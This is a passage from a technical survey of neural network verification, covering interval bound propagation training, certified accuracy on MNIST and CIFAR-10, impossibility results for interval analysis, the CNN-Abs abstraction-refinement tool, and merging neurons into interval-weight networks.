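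Training with the full box from the start usually fails. While the bounds are very wide, the worst-case scores favour the wrong classes by a large margin, and the quickest way to reduce the loss is to shrink all the weights until every class has the same score. The resulting network has perfectly tight bounds but cannot tell the classes apart, and with ten classes its loss is ln 10, about 2.3, for every image.

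Training therefore often begins with a few passes over the data that use only the ordinary loss. The radius then grows from 0 to its final value, in recent work exponentially for the first quarter of this phase and linearly afterwards. Gowal and colleagues needed hundreds of passes for it. They also minimised a mixture,

κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case loss,

in which κ falls from 1 to 0 as the box grows. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the schedule by starting from random weights of very low variance, which stops the bounds from exploding early on.

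### Why ordinary accuracy falls

When no ReLU clips its input, the radius of a class score is ε times a sum over all paths from any pixel to that score. Each path contributes the product of the absolute weights along it. Increasing any absolute weight widens the interval, so minimising the worst-case loss pushes absolute weights down. A weight stays large only if it adds more to the gap between the class scores than to their radii.

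Part of the resulting loss of accuracy would occur with any method that makes a network robust. The kernel (1, −1) responds to the difference between two neighbouring pixels, which at a faint edge may be only a few hundredths. If each pixel can change by 8/255, about 0.03, the response can change by 0.06, which is enough to hide the edge or create one. A robust classifier cannot rely on such edges, even if they help it classify unaltered photographs.

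The rest of the drop in accuracy is specific to interval arithmetic. IBP training also suppresses weights that are harmless in the real network but widen the box, such as the −1 in the matrix above. Several newer methods try to reduce this drop. CROWN-IBP keeps interval bounds for the hidden layers but uses CROWN's linear bounds for the output. SABR, from 2023, searches the box for an image that the network handles badly, then propagates only a smaller box around that image. MTL-IBP, from 2024, averages the worst-case loss with the loss on such an adversarial image. The loss in SABR is no longer a sound bound on the worst case, but the certificate is still valid because it depends only on the verifier that checks the finished network.

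### Certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves the label correct throughout the box. Training settings such as κ raise one while lowering the other, so comparing single networks can mislead. Kaulen and colleagues tried 300 combinations of settings per method and benchmark and compared the Pareto fronts, which consist of the networks that no other network beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

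All the networks in the table use the convolutional architecture CNN7, the usual choice in this field. Kaulen and colleagues certified theirs with the complete verifier α,β-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 300 on MNIST. The 2025 figures come from CTBench, a benchmark by Mao, Balauca and Vechev. Kaulen and colleagues picked a comparable network from their own front for each of these figures.

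| Test set and radius | Method | CTBench (2025), ordinary / certified | Kaulen and colleagues (2026), ordinary / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 98.5% / 93.8% | 98.5% / 94.0% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 98.5% / 93.9% | 97.9% / 93.3% |
| | SABR | 98.7% / 93.7% | 98.8% / 93.6% |
| | MTL-IBP | 98.7% / 93.9% | 98.7% / 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.5% / 56.0% | 69.2% / 56.0% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.6% / 57.1% | 76.3% / 60.9% |
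| | SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 80.2% / 64.4% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 79.9% / 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.5% / 35.3% | 51.0% / 35.4% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.3% / 32.6% | 52.5% / 34.4% |
| | SABR | 52.7% / 35.3% | 56.1% / 34.3% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.3% / 35.4% | 54.2% / 35.3% |

On MNIST, training for tight interval bounds lowers accuracy only slightly, although the radius of 0.3 is nearly a third of the range from black to white. Most pixels in a scanned digit are nearly black or nearly white, so a change of that size rarely makes one look like the other.

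CIFAR-10 is much harder. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, report that the ordinary accuracy of the best networks on it exceeds 95%. Training for a radius of 8/255 therefore lowers accuracy by about 40 percentage points, and even then only about a third of the images can be certified. The newer methods help at the small radius. At 8/255, plain IBP certifies as many images as any of them, and Kaulen and colleagues found that progress at this radius has been marginal since IBP first appeared.

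IBP alone does not prove all of these certificates. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the published SABR configuration for 2/255, CROWN without search certified 46% of the images, compared with the 63% originally reported for SABR with a complete verifier. Mixed losses seem to produce networks that are more robust than quick bounds can show, so the verifier has to search, which takes a long time. Checking the SABR networks on the front for 2/255 took 1,585 hours in total. A limit of 100 seconds per image cut this to 227 hours and left the front unchanged.

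The figures in the table are probably too high, because researchers usually choose their training settings by the results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings. At 2/255, the new fronts were worse throughout for every method.

### A reported failure on CIFAR-10

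Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) were much more pessimistic in *Veriphi*, concluding that IBP training suits simple images such as digits but fails on complex ones. In samples of 512 CIFAR-10 images, they could certify their IBP-trained network on 1% of images at a radius of 0.006 and on none at 0.008. They could certify a network trained on adversarial images on 67% and 58% at the same radii.

As a general claim, this conflicts with the table, where IBP-trained convolutional networks reach 56% at a radius of 2/255 (0.0078). Deshmukh and colleagues used a small fully connected network that applies the same layers repeatedly, and the worst-case term in their loss never had a weight above one half. Their IBP-trained network did about as well on CIFAR-10 as one with ordinary training (10% against 13% at a radius of 0.004), which suggests that the worst-case term had little effect. Their adversarial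 training also used a radius of 8/255, four times that of their IBP training.

They attribute the failure to interval error that grows "quadratically with network depth and input dimension" and becomes catastrophic when the number of inputs rises from 784 to 3,072. This is not supported by their formula, in which the width is proportional to the number of inputs, the radius, and the product of the weight norms of all layers. The width therefore grows linearly with the number of inputs and, if the norms are equal and above 1, exponentially with depth.

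The derivation above gives a similar product without a separate factor for the number of inputs, because the first layer's row sums already include a term for each input. With weights of the same size, four times as many inputs make the intervals four times as wide, and this factor enters the product only once. In a convolutional layer, the number of pixels does not matter, since each sum covers only one window.

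CIFAR-10's smaller radius in the experiment more than offsets its extra inputs. The number of inputs times the radius is about 18 for CIFAR-10 at radius 0.006, where IBP training gave 1%, and about 63 for MNIST at radius 0.08, where it gave 78%. With similar weights, the formula would make CIFAR-10 the easier case. Repeated use of the same layers is a more likely cause of wide bounds than the number of inputs, because each repetition multiplies the radius again, but the MNIST network also repeated its layers.

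Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the number of inputs from that of image complexity. Some of their measurements are also hard to accept. On MNIST, the certified share for the IBP-trained network rises from 18% at a radius of 0.01 to 78% at 0.08, although an image that is robust in the larger box is also robust in the smaller one. This one small study, with its doubtful figures, is weak evidence about IBP training of convolutional networks.

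### Networks built from monotone parts

The matrix example suggests a more drastic remedy, which is to forbid negative weights. Then |W| equals W, nothing cancels, and the interval for each output is exact. But such a network can only compute functions that never decrease when an input increases. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, recover other functions by subtracting one such network from another:

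Φ(x) = Φ+(x) − Φ−(x).

Φ+ and Φ− each take their smallest value at the lower corner a of a box and their largest at the upper corner b. Φ therefore lies between Φ+(a) − Φ−(b) and Φ+(b) − Φ−(a), and two ordinary evaluations of the network give both bounds. IBP gives the same bounds, because it is exact on each part and treats the final subtraction in the same way. The two evaluations were ten to eleven times faster than IBP in the same software library.

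All the looseness comes from the subtraction, and the amount depends on how the function is split into parts. Fingerhut and colleagues consider f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| on [0, 2], whose true range is [0, 1]. Writing f as x minus 2max(x − 1, 0) gives the enclosure [−2, 2], while writing it as min(x, 1) minus max(x − 1, 0) gives [−1, 1].

No split gives a smaller width than the second one. Fingerhut and colleagues proved that the width is at least the function's total variation, which is the largest total distance the output can travel, up and down, while the inputs only increase. They also proved that some pair of non-decreasing functions attains this minimum. In the example, the output rises by 1 and falls by 1, so the minimum width is 2.

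The bound also applies to the two-pixel function y = |x0 − x1| from the first section. If x0 rises from 0 to 1 and then x1 does the same, y rises to 1 and falls back to 0, a total change of 2. The best split is max(x0, x1) − min(x0, x1), which gives the enclosure [−1, 1]. This is as wide as the interval [0, 2] that IBP gives on the original network, so the new architecture doesn't tighten the bounds for this function.

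During training, Fingerhut and colleagues add the width of the enclosure, multiplied by a factor β, to the prediction error. In a model of a system of tanks, β = 0 gave a looseness of 1.88. With β = 0.01, the enclosure matched the range found by sampling, and accuracy hardly changed. A larger β could then narrow the enclosure only by flattening the function. At β = 1, R² (the share of the variation in the data that the predictions explain) had fallen from 0.9999 to 0.86.

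On eight-layer networks for a function of one variable, the new enclosure had a looseness of 1.05, against 1.26 for CROWN and 1.44 for zonotopes. Alpha-CROWN reached 1.002 but took about 20,000 times as long. On two-layer networks, the new enclosure was much looser than zonotopes, at 5.9 against 1.1. All the tests were small regression problems, so it is still unknown whether such an architecture could classify photographs.

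### Interval universal approximation

By the classical universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The theorem concerns the network's output at individual inputs. In 2020, Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved a version for interval bounds on ReLU networks, and *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended it to nearly all activation functions in use.

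For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a network N such that, for every box B in the region, the interval IBP computes for N on B contains [l + δ, u − δ] and lies inside [l − δ, u + δ], where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B. So if some function classifies the data robustly, there is also a network whose robustness IBP can prove.

The proof builds N from step functions. The expression ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. Multiplying x by a large number makes the rise steep. The difference of two shifted steps is close to 1 on one interval and close to 0 away from it. Adding one such difference for each input coordinate and applying another step gives a unit that detects whether the input lies in a particular grid cell.

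The construction cuts f horizontally into thin slices, each with its own sub-network that outputs about 1 where f is above the slice and about 0 where f is below it. Adding up the cells directly would fail because an input box may cover many of them, and their uncertainties would accumulate. Suppose f ranges from 0.3 to 0.5 on a box and each slice is 0.01 thick. The slices below 0.3 and above 0.5 are constant on the box and add almost no width. The twenty slices in between together contribute 0.2, the true width.

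The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten divisions per pixel, a 28 × 28 image needs 10^784 cells. Wang and colleagues showed that no efficient construction can exist, given a standard assumption in complexity theory. If one did, any network could be converted efficiently into a close copy with tight interval bounds, and a single IBP pass on the copy would give the approximate range of the original. But for networks with outputs between 0 and 1, finding the range to within any tolerance below ½ is harder than the NP-complete problems. At a tolerance of ½ the task is trivial, because answering ½ is never off by more than ½.

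Their result also applies when the developer already has a robust network and only wants an equivalent one that IBP can verify. Because it is a worst-case result, IBP training can still succeed on particular datasets, but success is not guaranteed.

### Impossibility results

Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network, convolutional or otherwise, is perfectly suited to interval analysis, even for a dataset of three numbers. The points −2 and 2 have a negative label and 0 has a positive one. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a network can be robust around each of them at every radius below 1. The network 1 − |x| = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is one example. But IBP cannot prove the correct sign around all three points at every radius below 1 for any ReLU network.

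Interval bounds are loose for 1 − |x|, computed as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). If x lies in [−c, c], each ReLU lies in [0, c], so the computed interval is [1 − 2c, 1], while the true range is [1 − c, 1]. For ½ ≤ c < 1, the output is always positive, but the computed interval includes 0.

In the general proof, the output is continuous and must change sign at −1 and at 1, so it is 0 at both points. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network has the same output at several points, then some box strictly inside the smallest box around them has a computed interval that contains this output. So the computed interval for some [a, b] strictly inside [−1, 1] contains 0. Some box around 0 with a radius below 1 contains [a, b], and its computed interval contains the one for [a, b], so it also contains 0. IBP therefore cannot prove the label at that radius.

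This seems to contradict interval universal approximation, but a small network shows how both can hold. Let s(x) be a ramp that is 0 up to 1 − η, rises to 1 at 1 + η and stays there:

s(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU((x − 1 + η)/(2η))).

The ramp is a single chain of operations, so its intervals are exact. For f(x) = 1 − 2s(x) − 2s(−x) with η = 0.05, IBP returns exactly 1 around 0 and exactly −1 around −2 and 2 for every radius up to 0.95. The proof around 0 works for radii below 0.975 and fails for radii of 0.975 or more. A smaller η brings this threshold as close to 1 as desired, but it stays below 1 for any one network.

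The interval universal approximation theorem allows an error δ. On intervals around 0, the function's true minimum falls towards 0 as the radius approaches 1, so for any fixed δ the minimum eventually becomes smaller than δ and the sign can no longer be proved. The theorem allows a different network for each δ, while Mirman and colleagues ask for one network that works at every radius.

Getting closer to the limit requires steeper ramps. The first weight in s is 1/(2η), which is 10 for η = 0.05 and 1,000 for η = 0.0005. IBP training pushes down the absolute values of weights, so it may well not find such solutions.

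Networks with one hidden layer have a much stricter limit. Mirman and colleagues place points 2 apart with alternating labels and show that, for a radius α of at most 1, IBP cannot prove any such network robust on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is nine or more for α = ½. They also construct a network with one hidden layer that is robust on any number of points, though IBP cannot prove it.

This is because a single layer has to build a ramp as the difference of two ReLUs, and both are active beyond the ramp. Their slopes cancel in the network, but interval analysis adds their widths, and each further change of label adds more width. In s(x), the second ReLU caps the value, so no width remains beyond the ramp. Sums of such ramps can therefore handle any number of alternating points.

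The impossibility proofs do not cover activation functions that both fall and rise, such as the absolute value. Treating |x| as a single operation makes the interval for 1 − |x| exact. But in preliminary experiments, Mirman and colleagues found that such functions made neither training nor proofs easier.

They present their theorems as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. The three-point theorem explains the gap poorly, because it depends on radii right up to half the distance between differently labelled points. Boxes of radius 8/255 touch only if the two photographs differ by at most 16/255 in every colour value of every pixel, which must be rare for photographs of different things. The hardness result of Wang and colleagues fits the gap better. Networks with high accuracy and tight interval bounds may well exist for CIFAR-10, but no known training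 method reliably finds them.

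## CNN-Abs: replacing a convolutional layer with interval inputs

Training for tight bounds only helps if the network can be retrained, but a fixed network can still be simplified separately for each verification query. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) presents CNN-Abs, a tool that does this. It deletes connections in one layer, gives the smaller network to an exact verifier, and puts connections back if the result is inconclusive. The experiments use Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, as the verifier.

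Intervals play a smaller part here than in IBP. CNN-Abs uses them only at the cut layer, and Marabou analyses the remaining network exactly.

### Cutting and pruning

For one query, CNN-Abs builds the abstract model as follows:

1. It chooses a convolutional or max-pooling layer deep in the network.
2. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron in that layer. The bounds hold for every image in the query's input box.
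3. It deletes the incoming edges of some or all of these neurons.
4. It treats each neuron that has lost its edges as a new input, free to take any value between its bounds.
5. It removes every earlier neuron from which no path to the output remains.

The abstraction is sound: every output of the original network for an image in the box is also an output of the abstract model. For any such image, each cut neuron has a value in the original network that lies within the neuron's bounds. If the abstract model receives these values as its new inputs, along with the same pixels, every remaining neuron computes the same value as in the original network, so the output is also the same.

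The converse fails, because the new inputs can take combinations of values that no image produces. Ostrovsky and colleagues illustrate this with an input x in [−1, 1], two hidden neurons h0 = x and h1 = x, and an output y = h0 − h1, which is always 0. Cutting the edge into h1 lets h1 take any value in [−1, 1], whatever x is. With x = 1 and h1 = −1, the output is 2.

Suppose the requirement is y < 5. The abstract model's output cannot exceed 2, so the proof succeeds even though the model greatly over-approximates the original network. If the requirement is y < 1, Marabou finds a violation at x = 1 and h1 = −1. But x = 1 gives h1 = 1 and y = 0 in the original network, so the counterexample is spurious.

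The cut removes the dependencies among the cut neurons and between those neurons and the pixels that stay in the model. The example shows the second loss, since h0 still depends on x but h1 does not.

### Why a cut removes so much of a convolutional network

Steps 3 and 4 reduce precision, and step 5 makes the model smaller. How much it shrinks depends on how the layers are connected.

In a fully connected network, each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. As long as one neuron in the cut layer keeps its edges, all the earlier layers still have a path to the output, so pruning removes nothing until every neuron in the cut layer has lost its edges.

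A convolutional neuron takes input from only a small window of the previous layer. The neurons in that window depend on a slightly larger window one layer further back, so the neurons that influence the original one form a cone that widens towards the image. Suppose a 20 × 20 layer follows layers of 24 × 24 and 22 × 22, with 3 × 3 kernels throughout. If only the central 4 × 4 block of the 20 × 20 layer keeps its edges, it depends on a 6 × 6 block one layer back (36 of 484 neurons) and an 8 × 8 block two layers back (64 of 576). Pruning removes the remaining 90% of neurons in those two earlier layers, along with their ReLUs, each of which might have forced a case split.

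These savings depend on which neurons stay connected. If one neuron in every 3 × 3 patch of the cut layer keeps its edges, the windows of these neurons lie side by side and cover practically the whole preceding layer. The cut then frees eight ninths of the neurons but removes almost nothing. Because a convolution reads all channels of its window, the cut disconnects a position in the preceding layer only if it frees every neuron, in every channel, that reads this position.

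The choice of layer involves a similar trade-off. Cutting at a deeper layer can remove more of the network, but the intervals there are usually wider, and wider intervals allow more behaviour that no image produces.

### Bounds for the cut neurons

CNN-Abs computes its intervals by linear programming rather than by propagating a box through the network. For an unstable ReLU, a linear programme can use the same upper line as DeepPoly and impose both lower bounds, 0 and the input, whereas DeepPoly can use only one of them. A solver then finds the smallest and largest values a neuron can take under all the constraints at once.

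In the two-pixel network y = ReLU(x0 − x1) + ReLU(x1 − x0), this gives the exact range [0, 1], because the constraints on both ReLUs involve the same pixels. CNN-Abs discards such dependencies only when it cuts the network.

Max-pooling also needs linear constraints. The simplest ones require y = max(x1, …, xk) to be at least each of its inputs and at most the largest of their upper bounds. The second constraint does not depend on the inputs' actual values. Ostrovsky and colleagues use tighter constraints, which lower an upper bound from 7 to 6.5 in their worked example. Even a small reduction helps, because any slack at a pooling layer widens the intervals at a cut after it.

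Other researchers have worked on the same problem. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that the usual linear constraints for a single ReLU are the best possible convex ones, while the usual constraints for max-pooling are not. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) gives a simple upper bound. Let xi be the input with the largest upper bound ui, and let uj be the second-largest upper bound. If li is at least uj, then xi is always the maximum and y = xi. Otherwise

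y ≤ uj + (ui − uj)/(ui − li) × (xi − li).

This holds because y is at most max(xi, uj), and the right-hand side is the line through the endpoints of that function's graph.

For x1 in [0, 3] and x2 in [1, 2], the formula gives y ≤ 2 + x1/3, while the crude constraint gives y ≤ 3. If a later neuron computes y − x1, the crude constraint bounds its output by 3. The formula bounds it by 2 − 2x1/3, which is at most 2, the true maximum, reached at x1 = 0 and x2 = 2.

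*Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) compares such bounds by their value at the centre of the input box. The average of a linear function over a box equals its value at the centre, so the upper bound with the lowest value there leaves the least volume between itself and the true function. In the example, the new bound is 2.5 at the centre (1.5, 1.5). No linear upper bound can be lower there, since the centre lies halfway between (0, 2), where the maximum is 2, and (3, 1), where it is 3.

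### The refinement loop

CNN-Abs uses Marabou to verify the abstract model. If Marabou finds no violation, the property holds and the loop stops. If it finds one, CNN-Abs runs the original network on the image from the counterexample. If the output violates the requirement, the property is false. Otherwise, the counterexample is spurious. CNN-Abs then restores the incoming edges of some cut neurons, along with the earlier neurons they depend on, and runs Marabou again.

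This scheme is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, and it is much older than neural network verification. Each round only removes behaviour, because a restored neuron can take fewer values than its interval allowed. The layer has finitely many neurons, so the loop eventually reaches the original network if no earlier round settles the query. CNN-Abs is therefore as complete as the verifier it uses, although it may reach the time limit first.

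A good choice of which neurons to restore first removes the spurious counterexample while keeping the model small. Ostrovsky and colleagues tried five heuristics, each of which scores every neuron in the cut layer and restores the high-scoring ones first. One kind of score depends on position and favours the middle of the grid, where the strokes of an MNIST digit usually lie. Another depends on activations, the neurons' values on sample images such as the queried image or others with the same label. The positional score has the added advantage of choosing neurons that are close together, whose cones overlap because they share most of their windows. Neurons chosen for their activations may be scattered across the grid, so restoring them brings back more of the earlier layers.

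The check for a spurious counterexample is subject to rounding error. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report counterexamples that violated a requirement on one machine and satisfied it on another. The organisers therefore scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. Such a borderline image could cause a refinement loop to restore neurons unnecessarily.

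### Results on MNIST

Ostrovsky and colleagues tested CNN-Abs on three convolutional MNIST networks with between 2,719 and 4,636 neurons. The robustness queries allowed each pixel to change by 0.01 to 0.03, ten to thirty times less than the 0.3 radius in the usual MNIST benchmark for certified training. Each tool received the same 900 queries.

Abstraction raised the number of solved queries from 506 with plain Marabou to 573 with CNN-Abs, a factor of 1.13. CNN-Abs proved 61 true properties on which Marabou timed out. On the queries that both tools solved, CNN-Abs took 84.3% of Marabou's runtime on average.

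The runtime figure excludes the 61 proofs that Marabou could not finish, where the abstraction helped most, and any query that Marabou solved but CNN-Abs did not. The number of solved queries is the better measure, and it shows a moderate gain. CNN-Abs left 327 of the 900 queries unsolved, even after refining the abstraction.

The gain came almost entirely from true properties. CNN-Abs proved 526 properties, 349 of them using only the first abstract model. It disproved 47, and for 33 of those it had to return to the full network.

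### Why false properties send the loop back to the full network

Disproving the requirement takes a real image that violates it, and the abstract model is poorly suited to finding one. The solver can violate the requirement by choosing values for the cut neurons, without having to find pixels that produce those values.

In the two-pixel network, for example, the requirement y ≤ 0.9 is false, but only images whose pixels differ by more than 0.9 violate it. Suppose the cut replaces both ReLU outputs with free variables in [0, 1]. Pruning then removes the pixels, and the solver can return 1 for both outputs, giving y = 2. This counterexample has no pixel values. If we fill them in with grey, (0.5, 0.5), the original network returns 0, so the loop refines the abstraction.

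In the second round, the first ReLU depends on the pixels again while the second is still free. The solver can return the same grey image with the free output at 1, which gives y = 1 in the abstract model and 0 in the original. The solver must look for pixels that differ by more than 0.9 only when the second ReLU is also restored, which brings back the full network. It could have returned x0 = 1 and x1 = 0 in the second round by luck, and similar luck may explain how CNN-Abs settled 14 false properties before reaching the full network.

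Suppose that an abstract round takes a fraction f of the time of a full query and settles a share p of the queries, and that the rest go straight to the full network. The average time per query is then f + (1 − p) times that of a full query, so the abstract round saves time if f < p. For the true properties that CNN-Abs proved, p was about two thirds for the first model alone, so that model would save time if it took less than about two thirds of the time of a full query. For the false properties, p was at most 14/47, or about 0.3, even counting every round before the last. This estimate is rough because it assumes that all queries take equally long, which they do not, and it covers only the queries that CNN-Abs solved.

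The obvious remedy is to search the original network for a real counterexample before abstracting anything. NNV, a tool in the 2025 competition, starts with such a search and attempts a proof only if it finds no counterexample.

### Cutting layers after 2022

CNN-Abs has had a modest influence, with 21 citations in a March 2026 copy of the Hebrew University's record of the paper. Its 15.7% reduction in runtime was measured with the version of Marabou available at the time. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a later version and notes that the first one reasoned about the network as a whole only to a limited extent. The reduction may be smaller or larger with a different solver.

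The leading verifiers use a different approach. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in the 2025 competition converge on linear bounds, computed on graphics processors, inside a branch-and-bound search. Marabou was not among the seven ranked tools. None of the seven teams describes deleting convolutional connections and restoring them. Two of the tools, nnenum and NNV, start with a coarse analysis and refine it when it fails, but this changes only their description of the reachable values, not the network. The largest convolutional benchmark, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but its easiest queries change a single pixel, so its size alone is a poor measure of what the tools can prove.

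One reason for the shift is probably that a linear bound still relates a neuron to the pixels, whereas a cut leaves only an interval. However, both approaches depend on good bounds in the middle of the network. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out that existing branch-and-bound tools compute these intermediate bounds once, at the start, and then tighten only the final layer. Loose intermediate bounds lead to deeper searches. The method tightens the bounds at any layer, using linear constraints that the search produces anyway. The α,β-CROWN team, whose tool won the competition, says that this can cut both problem size and running time by more than half when verifying the stability of neural controllers.

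Verifiers can also shrink a network without adding any behaviour. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) removes ReLUs that are inactive throughout the input box and merges those that are always active into a smaller set, which leaves the outputs on that box unchanged. This reduction produces no spurious counterexamples, so it needs no refinement loop. But it leaves in place the unstable ReLUs, which can be either active or inactive within the box and cause most of the work. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built a competition benchmark using their tool Relusplitter, which does the opposite. It turns stable ReLUs into unstable ones without changing what the network computes, making the same property harder to verify. A cut removes both stable and unstable units, but it adds behaviour.

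Abstraction and refinement are still used in methods that merge neurons instead of cutting edges. Cohen, Elboher and colleagues warned in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) that such methods often produce networks too coarse to be useful, and proposed abstracting the property together with the network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses refinement to find sets of input features that provably fix a network's answer. In its method, a finer model's behaviours are contained in the coarser model's only if the finer model merges no neurons that the coarser one kept apart. In CNN-Abs, the construction guarantees this containment. For convolutional networks, *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) first converts the network into an equivalent fully connected one and then over-approximates a reduced version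 of it. The reduction is optional, and without it the computed set of outputs is exact.

Some researchers in the Marabou community now work on certificates that a separate program can check. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), co-written by Katz, builds its smaller models with CORA, a toolbox that merges neurons. When a proof uses an abstract model, the certificate must cover both the proof on that model and the claim that the model contains every behaviour of the original. CORA's models make the second part harder because they are not ordinary neural networks.

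*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) also uses intervals at a hidden layer, but outside a refinement loop, to reuse proofs from one query to the next. Once a verifier has proved that the later layers handle every point in a box of hidden-layer values correctly, it only has to show that a new query's values at that layer fall inside the box. This works because similar images, such as two handwritten digits that look alike, tend to produce closer values in deeper layers. CNN-Abs needs a new box for every query, but it can restore connections when the box is too coarse.

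*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), by Hai Duong and colleagues, belongs to the same family of methods. In assume-guarantee reasoning, an analyst proves a statement about the output of one part of a system, then assumes it about the input of the next. Until recently, the standard query format described only a network's inputs and outputs, so it could not express such intermediate statements directly. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) lets a query name hidden nodes and constrain them, so an analyst can use any verifier that supports the format to check whether a hidden layer stays within given intervals. If the verifier confirms that it does, the analyst can treat the later layers as a separate network with a box as its input and examine them in a second query.

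## Merging similar neurons into a smaller interval network

CNN-Abs shrinks a network by cutting edges and letting the cut neurons range freely between their bounds. Merging instead replaces several neurons in a layer that behave alike with a single neuron, and uses intervals to cover their differences. The loss of precision depends on how alike the neurons are, and on whether the smaller network has to cover every possible input or only the images in one query.

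### Interval weights

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, proposed interval neural networks, in which each weight and bias is an interval. To run such a network, one picks a number from every interval and computes the layers as usual. Each input therefore has a set of possible outputs, depending on the numbers picked. The interval network can soundly replace an ordinary one if, for every input, this set contains the ordinary network's output.

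The construction divides the neurons of each hidden layer into groups and merges each group into one neuron, leaving the inputs and outputs unchanged. Each edge from a group A to a group B then needs an interval, but using the range of the original weights between the two groups is unsound.

Suppose an input x feeds two hidden neurons with weight 1 each, and both feed the output with weight 1. For x = 1, the output is 2. If we merge the two hidden neurons, every edge gets the interval [1, 1]. The output neuron then receives one contribution instead of two, so the merged network outputs 1, and its set of possible outputs does not contain the original output of 2.

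The correction is to multiply by the number of neurons in the source group. The edge from A to B gets the interval

[|A| × w_min, |A| × w_max],

where w_min and w_max are the smallest and largest original weights from A to B. In the example the second edge becomes [2, 2], and the output is 2 again. The size of B does not matter, because each neuron in B computes its own sum. For two groups of two neurons with weights 7, 10, 8 and 11 between them, the interval is [14, 22]. The bias of a merged neuron is simply the range of the original biases.

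The proof of soundness lets each merged neuron carry the average of its group's values. Let the values be v1, …, vn and let the weights into some later neuron be w1, …, wn. The group's contribution is the sum of wi × vi. The merged neuron contributes the same amount if its weight is

w = n × (w1v1 + … + wnvn)/(v1 + … + vn).

ReLU outputs are never negative, so the required weight given by the fraction is a weighted average of the original weights and lies in the interval from w_min to w_max. (If all the outputs are zero, any weight works.) The merged neuron must also be able to produce the average of its group's outputs. Its incoming weights can move gradually from those of the neuron with the lowest output to those of the neuron with the highest. Since ReLU is continuous, the merged neuron's output passes through every value in between, including the average.

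Merging unlike neurons is also sound, but it can make the output bounds much looser. In the network y = ReLU(x0 − x1) + ReLU(x1 − x0), with pixel values in [0, 1], each pixel has weight 1 into one hidden neuron and −1 into the other. Merging the two neurons gives each pixel the weight interval [−1, 1] and the outgoing edge the interval [2, 2]. When both pixel weights are 1, the output is 2(x0 + x1), which reaches 4. The merged network's output range is therefore [0, 4], which is four times as wide as the true range [0, 1] and twice as wide as the range interval arithmetic gives on the original network. If the two neurons had identical weights, merging them would not loosen the bounds.

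Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tested the method on one of the collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex was built for, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. They computed the output range of the interval network by mixed-integer linear programming, which handles linear constraints where some variables must be 0 or 1. The product of an unknown weight and an unknown neuron value is not linear. But neuron values are never negative, so the product is smallest and largest at the ends of the weight interval, and two linear inequalities can bound it.

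The solver did not finish on the original network. On the merged networks, solving time rose steeply with the number of neurons left after merging, while the upper bound on the output fell. The experiment used 30 random groupings for each network size. In the smallest networks, the upper bound varied by a factor of two depending on the grouping.

### When merging is sound

The proof uses two facts about ReLU. Its outputs are never negative, and any average of its outputs is also its output at some input between the original inputs. In *Abstract Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020) turned these facts into general conditions on the activation function.

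Their counterexample for negative outputs uses the leaky ReLU, which here returns x for positive x and x/2 for negative x. An input x feeds two hidden neurons with weights 1 and −1, and each hidden neuron feeds its own output. For x = 1 the outputs are 1 and −0.5. After the merge, both outputs are the value of the single hidden neuron times a weight from [0, 2], so they can never have opposite signs and the merged network cannot produce the true pair (1, −0.5).

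The condition about averages is a weaker form of the intermediate value property. For any inputs a1 ≤ … ≤ an, there must be some b between a1 and an at which the function returns the average of its values at a1, …, an. All continuous functions satisfy this. A threshold function that returns x when x ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise does not, because it never returns a value strictly between 0 and 1. If two hidden neurons output 1 and 0, their sum is 1, but the merged network gives only 0 or 2.

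Together, the two conditions are sufficient for soundness. Sotoudeh and Thakur also proved that neither can simply be dropped. For any activation function that jumps in this way, or that takes both positive and negative values, merging with intervals is unsound on some network.

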